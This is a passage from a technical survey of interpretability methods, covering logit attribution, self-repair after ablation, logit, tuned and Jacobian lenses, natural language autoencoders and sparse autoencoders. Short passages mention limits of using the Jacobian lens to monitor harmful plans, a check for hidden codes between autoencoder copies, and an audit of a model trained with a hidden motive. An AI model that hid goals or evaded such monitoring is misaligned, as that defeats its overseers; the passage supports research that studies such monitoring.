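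*READ* (2026), which presents an attribution method for video models, objects to the frozen scale for a related reason. If a fourth component wrote (1, 7), parallel to the existing stream, it would double the stream and leave the logit difference at 1.6, but the frozen-scale formula would credit it with half of that difference. *READ* instead credits each block with the change it makes to the normalised logit as the stream builds up. In the worked example, the logit difference would be 1.90 if the model stopped after the embedding and 1.11 if it stopped after attention, so attention gets −0.79.

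| Component | Frozen scale | Fall in logit difference when removed, scale recomputed | Change as the stream builds up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Embedding | 0.60 | 0.44 | 1.90 |
| Attention | 0.20 | −0.38 | −0.79 |
| MLP | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Sum | 1.60 | 0.55 | 1.60 |

The entries in the middle column don't sum to the logit difference, so they aren't a decomposition of it. Those in the last column do, but they depend on the order in which the components write to the residual stream.

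The choice matters in real language models. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) compares the first two measures for every attention head in GPT-2 Small, using 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens and the logit of the correct next token. The average gap between the two was 49% of the average size of the recomputed effect, with a 95% interval from 30% to 66%. This figure pools all the heads, so it doesn't show how often the ranking of the most important heads would change. The paper also describes a copy of GPT-2 Small fine-tuned to divide by a constant instead of the stream's own scale. In that copy the gap is zero, as the algebra requires. Its loss on validation text was 3.08, compared with 3.01 for a copy fine-tuned with normalisation left in.

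"Direct effect" can refer to either measure. Baroni and colleagues recompute the scale, whereas *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) holds it fixed. Attention's direct effect in the worked example is therefore −0.38 under one definition and 0.2 under the other.

### Why attribution and ablation disagree

The worked example removed attention but kept the MLP's output fixed. A real model would recompute that output from the changed stream, and every later layer's output could change too. McGrath and colleagues call the resulting change in the logit the *total effect* of the ablation. They define the *direct effect* as the change in the logit if every other component kept its original output.

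Direct attribution credits the last component that wrote in the answer's direction. If a head in layer 2 marks a name as relevant and a head in layer 9 copies that name to the final position, the layer 9 head gets the credit. The layer 2 head may get none, although the prediction would fail without it. Anything computed at an earlier token position has a direct effect of exactly zero because it can reach the final position only through an attention head. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* adds the case of a head whose output favours the answer only after a later MLP has transformed it.

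Components in early layers often have a large total effect and a small direct effect, which is no cause for suspicion. If a component's direct effect strongly favours the answer but removing the component barely changes the output, later components must have responded to the removal or the scale must have changed.

### Weight processing, step by step

Attribution code often relies on weight processing, and which steps are valid depends on the model's type of normalisation. LayerNorm, the normalisation in GPT-2, does slightly more than RMSNorm:

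$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot n + \beta, \qquad n = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the vector's coordinates, $\sigma$ is their standard deviation and $\beta$ is a learned constant.

The first step folds $\gamma$ and $\beta$ into the next layer. If that layer multiplies its input by $W$ and adds $b$, then

$$W(\gamma \odot n + \beta) + b = (W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma))\,n + (W\beta + b)$$

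The software stores the two brackets as the layer's new weights and constant, so the normalisation only has to produce $n$. The next layer's output doesn't change, but a hook placed just after the normalisation now reads $n$ instead of $\gamma \odot n + \beta$. Folding also works for RMSNorm, which has a gain but normally no $\beta$. The division by $\sigma$ can't be folded into the weights because $\sigma$ differs for every input. GPT-2 uses one matrix as both embedding and unembedding, so the software must make separate copies before it folds the last gain into the unembedding.

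The next step centres the weights that write to the stream. LayerNorm subtracts the mean from every vector it receives, so no layer uses the mean of the stream. The file of *further comments* that accompanies TransformerLens explains that we can therefore remove the mean from everything the embeddings, attention layers and MLPs write. The stream (1, 7) from the worked example would become (−3, 3). LayerNorm turns both vectors into (−1, 1), so nothing downstream changes. The step isn't valid for RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean. RMSNorm turns (1, 7) into (0.2, 1.4) and (−3, 3) into (−1, 1), so centring would change the logit difference in the example from 1.6 to 0.

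Centring the unembedding means subtracting the average unembedding vector from every token's vector. This shifts all the logits by the same amount, which doesn't change the softmax output. It works with either normalisation, but not in models such as Gemma 2 that apply a non-linear cap to the logits before the softmax. Centring changes individual logits but not the differences between them, which is another reason to study differences.

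TransformerLens also folds value biases into the attention layer's output bias. In models such as GPT-2, each head adds a constant to its value vectors. Because attention weights sum to one, this constant adds the same vector to the head's output at every token. Moving that vector to the output bias leaves the layer's total unchanged but removes a fixed amount from each head's own output and attribution.

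| Step | Activations that change | LayerNorm | RMSNorm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fold normalisation weights | output of each normalisation | valid | valid |
| Centre writing weights | residual stream | valid | invalid |
| Centre unembedding | individual logits | valid | valid |
| Fold value biases | values and head outputs | valid | valid |

`HookedTransformer` applied this processing by default, but `TransformerBridge`, which Larson announced on 17 April 2026, applies it only after a call to `enable_compatibility_mode()`. According to TransformerLens' migration guide, this call applies all four steps in the table, and the user can switch off any of them. A fifth option, which refactors the attention matrices, is still off by default. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* page labels it experimental. Setting `no_processing=True` restores the old interface without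 changing the weights.

According to the migration guide, direct logit attribution may depend on the old processing. Code that projects onto the plain unembedding vectors is correct only if $\gamma$ is already folded into them. On raw weights, it returns different contributions without raising an error. Code that explicitly applies the gain and centring should give the same attributions with either loader, apart from the constants that folding moves out of the heads.

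### Components that erase earlier outputs

Attribution can mislead even with correct code and a sensible scale. Elhage and colleagues suspected that some components delete what earlier ones wrote to free up room in the stream. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in GELU-4L, a four-layer model with a 512-dimensional stream. They measured how much of a component's output $b$ remains in a later stream $a$ with the projection ratio

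$$\mathrm{PR}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}$$

which is 1 if the output is fully present and 0 if none is left. On 300 samples of training text, the output of head 2 in layer 0 stayed close to 1 until the end of layer 1. After the attention heads of layer 2 it fell to a median of 0.12. Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote in the opposite direction, and together they removed a median of 90.7% of the output.

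To check that the six heads were responding to the earlier head, Janiak and colleagues removed the earlier head's output only from the vectors used to compute the six heads' values. The projection ratio after layer 2's attention was then 0.91, so most of the erasure depended on the six heads receiving that output.

They then looked for prompts on which the method would be misleading. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", for which the model's logit for "bottom" is 1.07 higher than for "top". Attribution assigns the layer 0 head a sizable share of this difference. But when they replaced the head's input with 300 unrelated texts, its attribution barely changed, and the same happened on three other prompts. When they repeated the test on the heads with the highest attributions for each prompt, those attributions changed sharply.

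The attribution's arithmetic is correct. The head does write towards "bottom", and the six erasing heads have their own, mostly negative entries in the same sum. Over a larger sample of text, those six heads cancelled an average of about 61% of the first head's apparent contribution. But one large entry doesn't show that the head used the prompt to work out the answer. Janiak and colleagues recommend testing prompts with different correct answers, because a head that favours "bottom" regardless of context will help on some prompts and hurt on others. They also recommend patching activations as a second check. They studied one head in one small model and make no claim about how common such heads are.

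Weaker erasure seems to be common in larger models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) compared the outputs of adjacent layers on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer's output tended to partly oppose the previous layer's. The cosine similarity between the two outputs averaged about −0.2, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions. For two outputs of equal length, −0.2 means that the second cancels a fifth of the first, far less than in GELU-4L. The next layer almost completely reverses some directions but strengthens others.

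Patrawala and colleagues also changed the strength of one layer's output in the next layer's input, and the opposition grew roughly in proportion. This suggests that the second layer responds to the first, rather than both responding to something earlier. They didn't find the pattern in GPT-2 or Phi. Much of the early work on attribution used GPT-2, so that work may understate how many entries cancel in newer models.

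### Components that compensate for an ablation

Ablation has the opposite weakness, because later components can make up for what the researcher removed. McGrath and colleagues studied this in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model with 32 layers, using 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts (resample ablation). They recorded every layer's direct contribution to the model's preferred token before and after each ablation.

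For most prompts and layers, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than its direct effect. We would expect it to be at least as large, because ablation also deprives later layers of the ablated layer's output. In the paper's examples, a later attention layer contributed more once an earlier one was ablated. The paper calls this the *Hydra effect*, after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLP layers that normally lower the preferred token's logit also lowered it less. The response was most predictable at layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance in the changes downstream. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model was trained without dropout, a method that switches off parts of a network at random during training, which earlier researchers had suspected as the cause.

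Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single heads on ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, across several model families. The amount varied greatly from token to token, and on some tokens the logit ended up higher than before the ablation.

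Part of this is the normalisation effect from the worked example. If ablation changes the scale from $S$ to $S'$ and nothing else responds, the logit changes by

$$\Delta\mathrm{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\mathrm{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}$$

where $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect at the original scale. The same formula works for a logit difference. With $S = 5$, $S' = 3.54$, a logit difference of 1.6 and $\Delta\mathrm{DE} = -0.2$, the two terms are about 0.66 and −0.28, which gives the rise of 0.38 found earlier.

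Rushing and Nanda found the same thing in Pythia-160M. They ablated a head in the last layer (labelled 10 in their text but 0 in the caption), so only normalisation could change in response. Setting the head's output to zero sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head's direct effect was positive. For another head, they looked at the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The normalisation scale shrank on all of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with zero, on 99% when they used its mean output, and on 91% when they used its output on other text.

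They estimate that changes in scale make up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, and warn that this is a rough indication. In their list of findings, they give the figure as 30% of the self-repair, which is a different ratio. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), a study of damage to GPT-2 XL, keeps the original scale for every component and reports what the contributions don't explain as a separate term.

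Erasure accounts for another part of self-repair. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron that reads the head's output subtracts 0.7. If we ablate the head, the neuron has nothing to erase, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1, even though no other component has replaced the head. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often do much of the erasing. For one head in Llama-7B, the most important of the 11,008 neurons in the final MLP made up for 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases.

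They advise researchers either to avoid zero ablation or to freeze the normalisation scale while ablating. They also suggest *path patching*, described by Goldowsky-Dill and others in 2023, which changes a component's output along chosen routes only. Because the stream is a sum, the researcher can easily do this by subtracting the original output from the input to one later component and adding the replacement. Everything else still receives the original. Janiak and colleagues did this when they hid the layer 0 head's output from the six erasing heads. Changing only the route to the final normalisation gives the direct effect with the scale recomputed, as Baroni and colleagues measured it.

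Path patching separates a head's direct effect from the responses of later components, but researchers still have to decide which paths count towards the head's importance. Rushing and Nanda expect self-repair to interfere little with identifying which heads belong to a mechanism, because it is usually incomplete and a few heads matter far more than the rest, though borderline heads may be misclassified. They leave open whether a head is irrelevant, or important but backed up, when later components completely replace its large direct effect.

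## Reading the residual stream as words

Attribution tools split the final logits among components. Another group of tools turns the whole residual stream at an intermediate layer into a list of tokens or a paragraph of text. These tools differ mainly in how much a researcher has to train before using them, which ranges from nothing to two complete language models.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked inside Anthropic's models for intermediate steps that the models don't write out. One of their prompts is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", which Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes with "8". The model presumably has to identify the animal as a spider first, though "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

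### The logit lens

The *logit lens* applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding $W_U$ to the stream $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$, as if the model ended there:

$$\mathrm{logitlens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell))$$

This method needs no data or training. It outputs a probability for every token, which measures how far the residual stream already points in that token's unembedding direction. The logit differences in the attribution example for a model that stopped early are computed this way.

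With the spider prompt, a user would hope to see "spider" in the middle layers and "8" near the end. Gurnee and colleagues show readings for a similar prompt, where the intermediate step is "Mars" and the answer is "red". The logit lens returns fragments such as "vah" and "valea" until about 58% of the way through the model, and both words appear in the later layers.

The model may have identified the animal before the logit lens shows the word, because earlier layers may represent the animal along a different direction from the word's unembedding vector. Suppose the unembedding vector for "spider" is (0, 1), but an early layer represents spiders along (1, 0), and a later layer copies the first coordinate into the second. If the early stream is (2, 0), the logit lens gives "spider" a score of 0 (ignoring normalisation). The final stream is (2, 2), which gives it a score of 2.

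### The tuned lens

The *tuned lens* corrects for such changes with a learned affine map at each layer, replacing $h_\ell$ with $A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell$ before the normalisation and unembedding. A researcher trains the matrix $A_\ell$ and the constant vector $b_\ell$ on text so that the resulting probabilities match the model's final ones as closely as possible. This requires no labelled data. The output is an estimate from layer $\ell$ of the model's final prediction.

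This objective makes intermediate steps harder to find. On the Mars prompt, the tuned lens shows "red" from 38% of the way through the model and ranks "Mars" lower. It might well show "8" equally early on the spider prompt. That wouldn't mean the model had already computed the number of legs, because the map could have learned that streams of this kind usually lead to a small number.

Gurnee and colleagues found that $A_\ell$ has almost no effect in the first third of the model. Nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens there comes from $b_\ell$, which is the same for every input. So the tuned lens can predict better than the logit lens without extracting any more information from the stream.

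### The Jacobian lens

The *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, uses the model's own derivatives instead of a trained map. A small change to the stream at token position $t$ changes the final stream at that position and at later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives that gives this change to first order. Gurnee and colleagues average it over positions and over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, drawn from text like that used in pretraining:

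$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens. In the small spider example,

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

which turns (2, 0) into (2, 2) and recovers the score of 2. That example is linear, so its derivative never changes. In a real model the derivative depends on the prompt, and the average keeps what holds across many contexts. A high score for "spider" means that an activation like this one tends to make the model output "spider", now or later. The score doesn't tell us whether the model is using the idea of a spider on this particular prompt.

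In Sonnet 4.5, "spider" appears in the J-lens at intermediate layers. Lin and Chanin got "spiders" as the top entry when they tried the question on a Qwen model. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the top-ranked number in the J-lens on Opus 4.5 is first 21, then 42, and 49 only in the last layers.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts with a known intermediate word. The J-lens found the word most reliably on all six, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step factual questions like the spider one. It beat both other lenses even when fitted on only 10 prompts. But they chose words that were not in the prompt and were not the model's next prediction, so the test penalises the tuned lens, which is trained to predict the model's output. The tuned lens is best at predicting that output at every depth, and the J-lens is worse at it than the logit lens through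 most of the model.

### Swapping the spider for an ant

To find out whether the model uses the spider representation, someone has to change it. Each token has a J-lens vector, which is its row of $W_U J_\ell$. Gurnee and colleagues put the vectors for "spider" and "ant" side by side in a matrix $V$ and exchange the activation's coordinates along them:

$$c = V^{\dagger} h, \qquad h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

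Here $V^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, and $\sigma$ swaps the two entries of $c$. For example, if the coordinates are 3 for "spider" and 0.5 for "ant", they become 0.5 and 3. Everything outside the plane of the two vectors stays the same. Making this swap at every token position changes the model's top answer from "8" to "6".

The edit swaps in "ant" without specifying the number six, so later layers seem to have retrieved the number of legs an ant has. Another explanation is that the "ant" vector contains some of the direction for "6". To test this, the researchers also swapped the answers directly and applied both kinds of swap at different depths. Swapping the animals took effect a median of about 17% earlier, which suggests the model uses the animal before it has computed the answer.

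Across 50 two-step prompts, with replacements chosen at random from the same category, the swap produced the matching answer in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Another test used the same replacement in questions about different properties, such as changing France to China when asking for the capital, language or continent. This worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double the strength. The failures were mostly cases where the original concept was already weak in the lens, especially number words. The model may handle small numbers some other way, or its representation of them may not align with the J-lens vectors for those tokens.

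A word can also appear in the lens without affecting the task. When Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared about equally often whether the task was to name the language, name an author who wrote in it, continue the passage or detect a switch to another language. Swapping Spanish for French in the model's activations changed the named language, and changed the named author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. The model still continued the passage in Spanish and noticed an inserted French sentence, a difference between the tasks that the lens alone would not have revealed.

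In the middle layers, about 25 J-lens vectors are typically active at once, and together they explain at most 10% of an activation's variance. Yet they seem to matter a great deal for two-step questions. The researchers built a separate vector for each intermediate concept from average activations and split it into a part made of J-lens vectors and a remainder. Swapping the J-lens part changed the answer in 61% of trials, although it held only about 10–15% of the vector's variance. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in 6% when they also held the relevant J-lens coordinates at their original values.

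Gurnee and colleagues argue from such results that language models have something like the "global workspace" proposed in a neuroscience theory, a small shared store that many processes can read. Someone can find the lens useful without accepting this claim. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic requested, uses separate terms for the technique (the J-lens) and the set of activations it picks out (the J-space).

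The paper lists several limits of the J-lens. It has vectors only for single tokens, so it has none for "blackmail", which takes several. It returns a list of concepts, such as "spider", "legs" and "eight", without showing how they are connected. Some readings make no sense, and the researchers haven't measured how often this happens. Readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise, either because nothing there is ready to be put into words or because the averaged derivatives fail that far from the output. The researchers don't claim that monitoring the J-lens would catch every harmful plan, since a well-practised behaviour might bypass the lens's directions.

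### Natural language autoencoders

A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) describes an activation in sentences instead of listing single tokens. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model under study. The *activation verbalizer* receives an activation in place of one token's embedding and writes a description $z$ of about 500 tokens. The *activation reconstructor* sees only this description and tries to produce the original activation. Training minimises the squared error between the two:

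$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathrm{AV}(\cdot \mid h)}\left[\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2\right]$$

The researchers first scale every activation to length 1, so the description doesn't have to convey the activation's size. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, while the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning and gets higher rewards for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions.

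Some early runs drifted into garbled text even as reconstruction improved. To avoid this, the researchers first train both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of text snippets. They prompted Opus to say what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each snippet. Training on these summaries gives the descriptions their style and, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge, introduces unknown biases.

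The reported fidelity is the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for a reconstructor that always returns the average activation and 1 for a perfect one. NLAs reach about 0.3 to 0.4 after the initial training on summaries, and 0.6 to 0.8 once training is finished.

A description can score well and still contain false statements, because the objective compares vectors, not the truth of the text. For a passage on Korean history, one NLA named a historical source, *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage doesn't mention. The wrong title still indicates the topic and period, which may be most of what reconstruction requires. Other false statements may do little harm to the reconstruction. In tests, deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting related false claims hurt it more than deleting unrelated false claims. These differences were too noisy to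 use for judging individual claims. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat through training, even as reconstruction improved.

The researchers also looked for a private code between the two copies. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered fidelity only slightly, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text. Broad themes were right more often than details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens.

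Suppose an NLA's description of the spider prompt mentions a spider. The target model may have identified the animal, or the verbalizer, which is itself a language model, may have extracted only "spins webs" from the activation and inferred the spider. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a verbalizer could in principle make such inferences. Checking the description against the prompt wouldn't show which model made the inference, because "spider" is correct either way.

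Researchers can also use an NLA to swap one concept for another in a model's activation. For example, they change "spider" to "ant" in the description, run both versions through the reconstructor and add the difference between the two vectors to the activation. They should leave any mention of eight legs unchanged, because writing "six" could push the model towards "6" directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a rhyme that Opus 4.6 was about to end with "rabbit". Changing the description to one about a mouse worked about half the time, with some odd completions. Replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction of the edited text didn't change the rhyme. That method did work on Haiku 3.5, with an NLA for a layer already known to matter for rhyme planning.

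Even with these errors, the descriptions can give an investigator useful leads. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test in which an AI agent had to find the hidden motive researchers had trained into a model. Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA found it in 12–15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools.

### Shared lenses and comparable readings

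Anthropic released code for both of its methods. Lin and Chanin report that by 10 July 2026, Neuronpedia offered pre-fitted J-lenses for 36 models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, and let visitors use 12 of them online. The files are in a Hugging Face folder titled *jacobian lens*. Lin and Chanin also noticed that swaps in smaller models easily go too far, so users have to apply them at fewer layers.

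Fewer NLAs are available because they take far more compute to train. Training one for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs, after the initial training on summaries. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, list two that Anthropic trained, for layer 41 of Gemma 3 27B and layer 53 of Llama 3.3 70B. They also ask for reliable NLA benchmarks that are hard to game. Neuronpedia's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the page for trying them out, includes a "Multi-Hop Animal" demonstration. Neuronpedia later added an NLA for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, which handled simple concepts but didn't reproduce the rhyme-planning result.

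Others soon fitted J-lenses of their own:

- *JLence* reimplements the method from its description for small Qwen and Gemma models. Its derivatives agree with a direct numerical estimate to within about 1–2%.
- *jspace-lenses* provides lenses for Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, with the Jacobian estimated from random projections. For Llama it uses 32 projections, whereas the exact calculation takes one backward pass for each of the stream's 4,096 dimensions.
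- *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* pairs ordinary J-lenses for eight models with a variant that changes how derivatives pass back through the network.

If two programs' matrices agree, the programs compute the same lens. Swap experiments on open models are still needed to test whether those models use these directions as Claude does.

Even getting the matrices to agree takes care. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* records four wrong attempts by its developer. All four gave plausible numbers, and only a comparison with a published lens exposed the errors. Agreement requires following the convention that "layer $\ell$" means the stream leaving that layer, not the stream entering it.

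The original paper could lead to similar mistakes. Its main formula takes derivatives of the final layer's stream, but according to an appendix, the lens for Sonnet 4.5 uses the second-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes adds noise. A fitting script on another page titled *jacobian lens* gives the target layer of Neuronpedia's lenses as −1, which in Python normally means the last. The formula also averages over later positions, whereas the paper's pseudocode adds them up. If every pair of positions counts equally and all sequences have the same length, the two matrices differ only by a constant factor, which the final normalisation removes. But averaging over later positions separately for each starting position changes more than the matrix's scale.

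| Tool | What to hold fixed when comparing readings |
| --- | --- |
| Logit lens | model version, hook point, final normalisation and its gain |
| Tuned lens | the same, plus the fitted maps and their training text |
| J-lens | the same as the logit lens, plus target layer, averaging over positions, treatment of attention, estimator and fitting text |
| NLA | model version, layer, both trained copies, scale of the inserted activation and number of sampled descriptions |

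The number of samples matters because the verbalizer samples its words at random and can describe the same activation differently on different runs. For the J-lens, *Jacobian Lens Playground* recommends about 100 prompts for a first attempt, compared with 1,000 for the released lenses. *jspace lenses*, a separate collection covering five open models, lists the number of prompts and the exact model revision for each lens, which makes its readings easier to check.

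Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* lists a post from 15 October 2026 that introduces a "J++ Lens", described as a better Jacobian lens. A word such as "spider" could rank higher with the new lens than with the old one because of the lens alone, so anyone comparing two models should use the same version for both.

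## Sparse autoencoders and the libraries that train them

The lenses in the previous section express an activation in the model's own vocabulary or in sentences. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a new set of directions from a large sample of activations, and researchers work out afterwards what the directions mean, if anything. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, start from the standard version. Its encoder turns an activation $x$ into latents $f$, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

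$$z = W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}, \qquad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(z), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

The numbers in $z$ are the pre-activations, and ReLU replaces the negative ones with zero. The vector $d_i$ is the direction of latent $i$, and the two $b$ vectors are learned constants. There are usually many more latents than dimensions in $x$. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise

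$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, called the L1 penalty, discourages using many latents, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. Penalising the number of active latents would be more direct, but a small change to a latent's value normally leaves that number unchanged, so the count provides no useful gradient for gradient descent.

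### One dictionary, different codes

Most variants keep the decoder and change how $z$ becomes $f$, which alone can change the result a great deal. Suppose a dictionary has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the encoder is the transposed decoder, and there are no biases. Each pre-activation is the dot product of the input with one direction, so the input (3, 4) gives pre-activations of 3, 4 and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.

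ReLU keeps all three pre-activations, so the decoder adds (3, 0), (0, 4) and (3, 4) and outputs (6, 8), twice the input. The third direction alone reconstructs the input, and the first two together add it a second time. A *TopK* SAE keeps only the $k$ largest pre-activations, and a *JumpReLU* SAE keeps those above a threshold.

| Encoder | Latents | Rebuilt activation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | 3, 4, 5 | (6, 8) |
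| TopK, k = 1 | 0, 0, 5 | (3, 4) |
| TopK, k = 2 | 0, 4, 5 | (3, 8) |
| JumpReLU, threshold 4.5 | 0, 0, 5 | (3, 4) |

So the directions don't determine which latents are active on a token. Activating a second latent also makes the reconstruction worse here, because TopK doesn't account for the overlap between the directions it selects.

A trained ReLU encoder would do better than this, since it can learn different weights and negative biases. But a negative bias also lowers the values of the latents that stay active. With a bias of −4.5 on every latent, ReLU gives 0, 0 and 0.5. It selects the right latent but reduces its value from 5 to 0.5, so the decoder returns (0.3, 0.4). JumpReLU selects the same latent and keeps its value at 5.

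### Shrinkage

The L1 penalty has a similar side effect. Take an input that lies exactly along one latent's direction, with strength $a$, and suppose that direction has length 1. The loss is $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is smallest at

$$f = \max\left(0,\; a - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)$$

With $\lambda = 1$, an input of strength 5 gets a latent value of 4.5, and an input of strength 0.4 gets zero. The penalty removes weak latents, as intended, but it also makes strong ones too small, which researchers call shrinkage.

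Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced the Gated SAE to separate the two effects. One part of the encoder decides which latents are active, and another decides how strong they are:

$$f = \mathbf{1}[\pi > 0] \odot \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{mag}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{mag}}), \qquad \pi = W_{\text{gate}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{gate}}$$

The L1 penalty applies only to the positive part of $\pi$, so it doesn't shrink the strengths. The gate's values are also trained to reconstruct the activation through a frozen copy of the decoder. Without this, the gate would get no useful gradient, because its on-off output is flat almost everywhere.

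JumpReLU avoids shrinkage by penalising the number of active latents. It replaces the missing gradient with an approximation in which only pre-activations close to a latent's threshold $\theta_i$ affect that threshold. The width of this zone around the threshold is the *bandwidth*. In the example, with a threshold of 4.5 and a bandwidth of 2, the zone runs from 3.5 to 5.5 and includes both 4 and 5. With a bandwidth of 0.05 it includes neither, so this input would not change the thresholds.

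SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders* covers two versions of the JumpReLU penalty. Google DeepMind's original counts the active latents, while Anthropic's version replaces the count with a tanh function, which rises smoothly from 0 and levels off near 1 for strongly active latents. The example settings use a bandwidth of 0.01 for the original and 2 for the tanh version. SAELens' developers find the tanh version a bit easier to train, and recommend at least 2 billion training tokens for the original. Readers can't tell which version researchers used if a paper specifies only "JumpReLU".

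### Latents that never activate

Some latents, called *dead latents*, are zero on every input. If a latent's pre-activation is always negative, ReLU gives it no gradient, so its weights are unlikely to recover. The same thing happens in a TopK SAE to a latent that is never in the top $k$. If a quarter of the latents in a dictionary of 16,384 are dead, only 12,288 are in use.

SAELens' developers suggest raising the L1 penalty gradually at the start of training, which gives latents time to become useful before the penalty pushes them to zero. Another common remedy is an auxiliary loss that trains the dead latents to rebuild what the live ones missed. If the input is (3, 4) and the live latents rebuild (3, 0), the dead ones are trained to rebuild (0, 4). The SAELens contributor chanind (2026) added an optional version of this loss for Matryoshka SAEs, which train several nested dictionaries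 at once. This version trains each dead latent on the error at its own nesting level.

### BatchTopK and its conversion to a threshold

TopK gives every token the same number of latents, although a comma probably needs fewer than a technical term. *BatchTopK* applies the limit to a whole batch. For a batch of $B$ tokens, it keeps the $B \times k$ largest pre-activations, regardless of which tokens they belong to. The average number of active latents per token (L0) is therefore $k$, and researchers can set it directly instead of searching for a penalty that produces it.

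But the latents active on a token now depend on the rest of the batch. With the same three directions and $k = 1$, a batch of (3, 4) and (1, 0) has pre-activations 3, 4, 5 for the first token and 1, 0, 0.6 for the second. The two largest, 5 and 4, both belong to (3, 4), so its reconstruction is (3, 8). If the second token is instead (5, 0), with pre-activations 5, 0, 3, each token keeps one latent and (3, 4) is reconstructed exactly.

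This makes it awkward to study what a latent does on one sentence. *BatchTopK* therefore replaces the batch rule after training with a fixed threshold, which is the smallest value kept in each batch, averaged across batches. In the example, the smallest kept values are 4 and 5, so the threshold is 4.5, and (3, 4) gets a single latent whatever else is in the batch. The conversion seems to do little harm because, as the post points out, the batch rule is roughly a noisier version of the same threshold. Swapping TopK and BatchTopK after training worked badly.

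SAELens converts BatchTopK SAEs to JumpReLU SAEs when it saves them. A collection of "JumpReLU" files may therefore contain some SAEs that learned a separate threshold for each latent and others that were given a single shared threshold during conversion.

The conversion can also change L0. With a threshold of 4.5, the four tokens in the two example batches have three active latents in total, an average of 0.75 per token instead of 1. The two averages should be close on realistic data that resembles the training text, but someone who applies the SAE to source code or another language should measure L0 again.

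### Matryoshka SAEs

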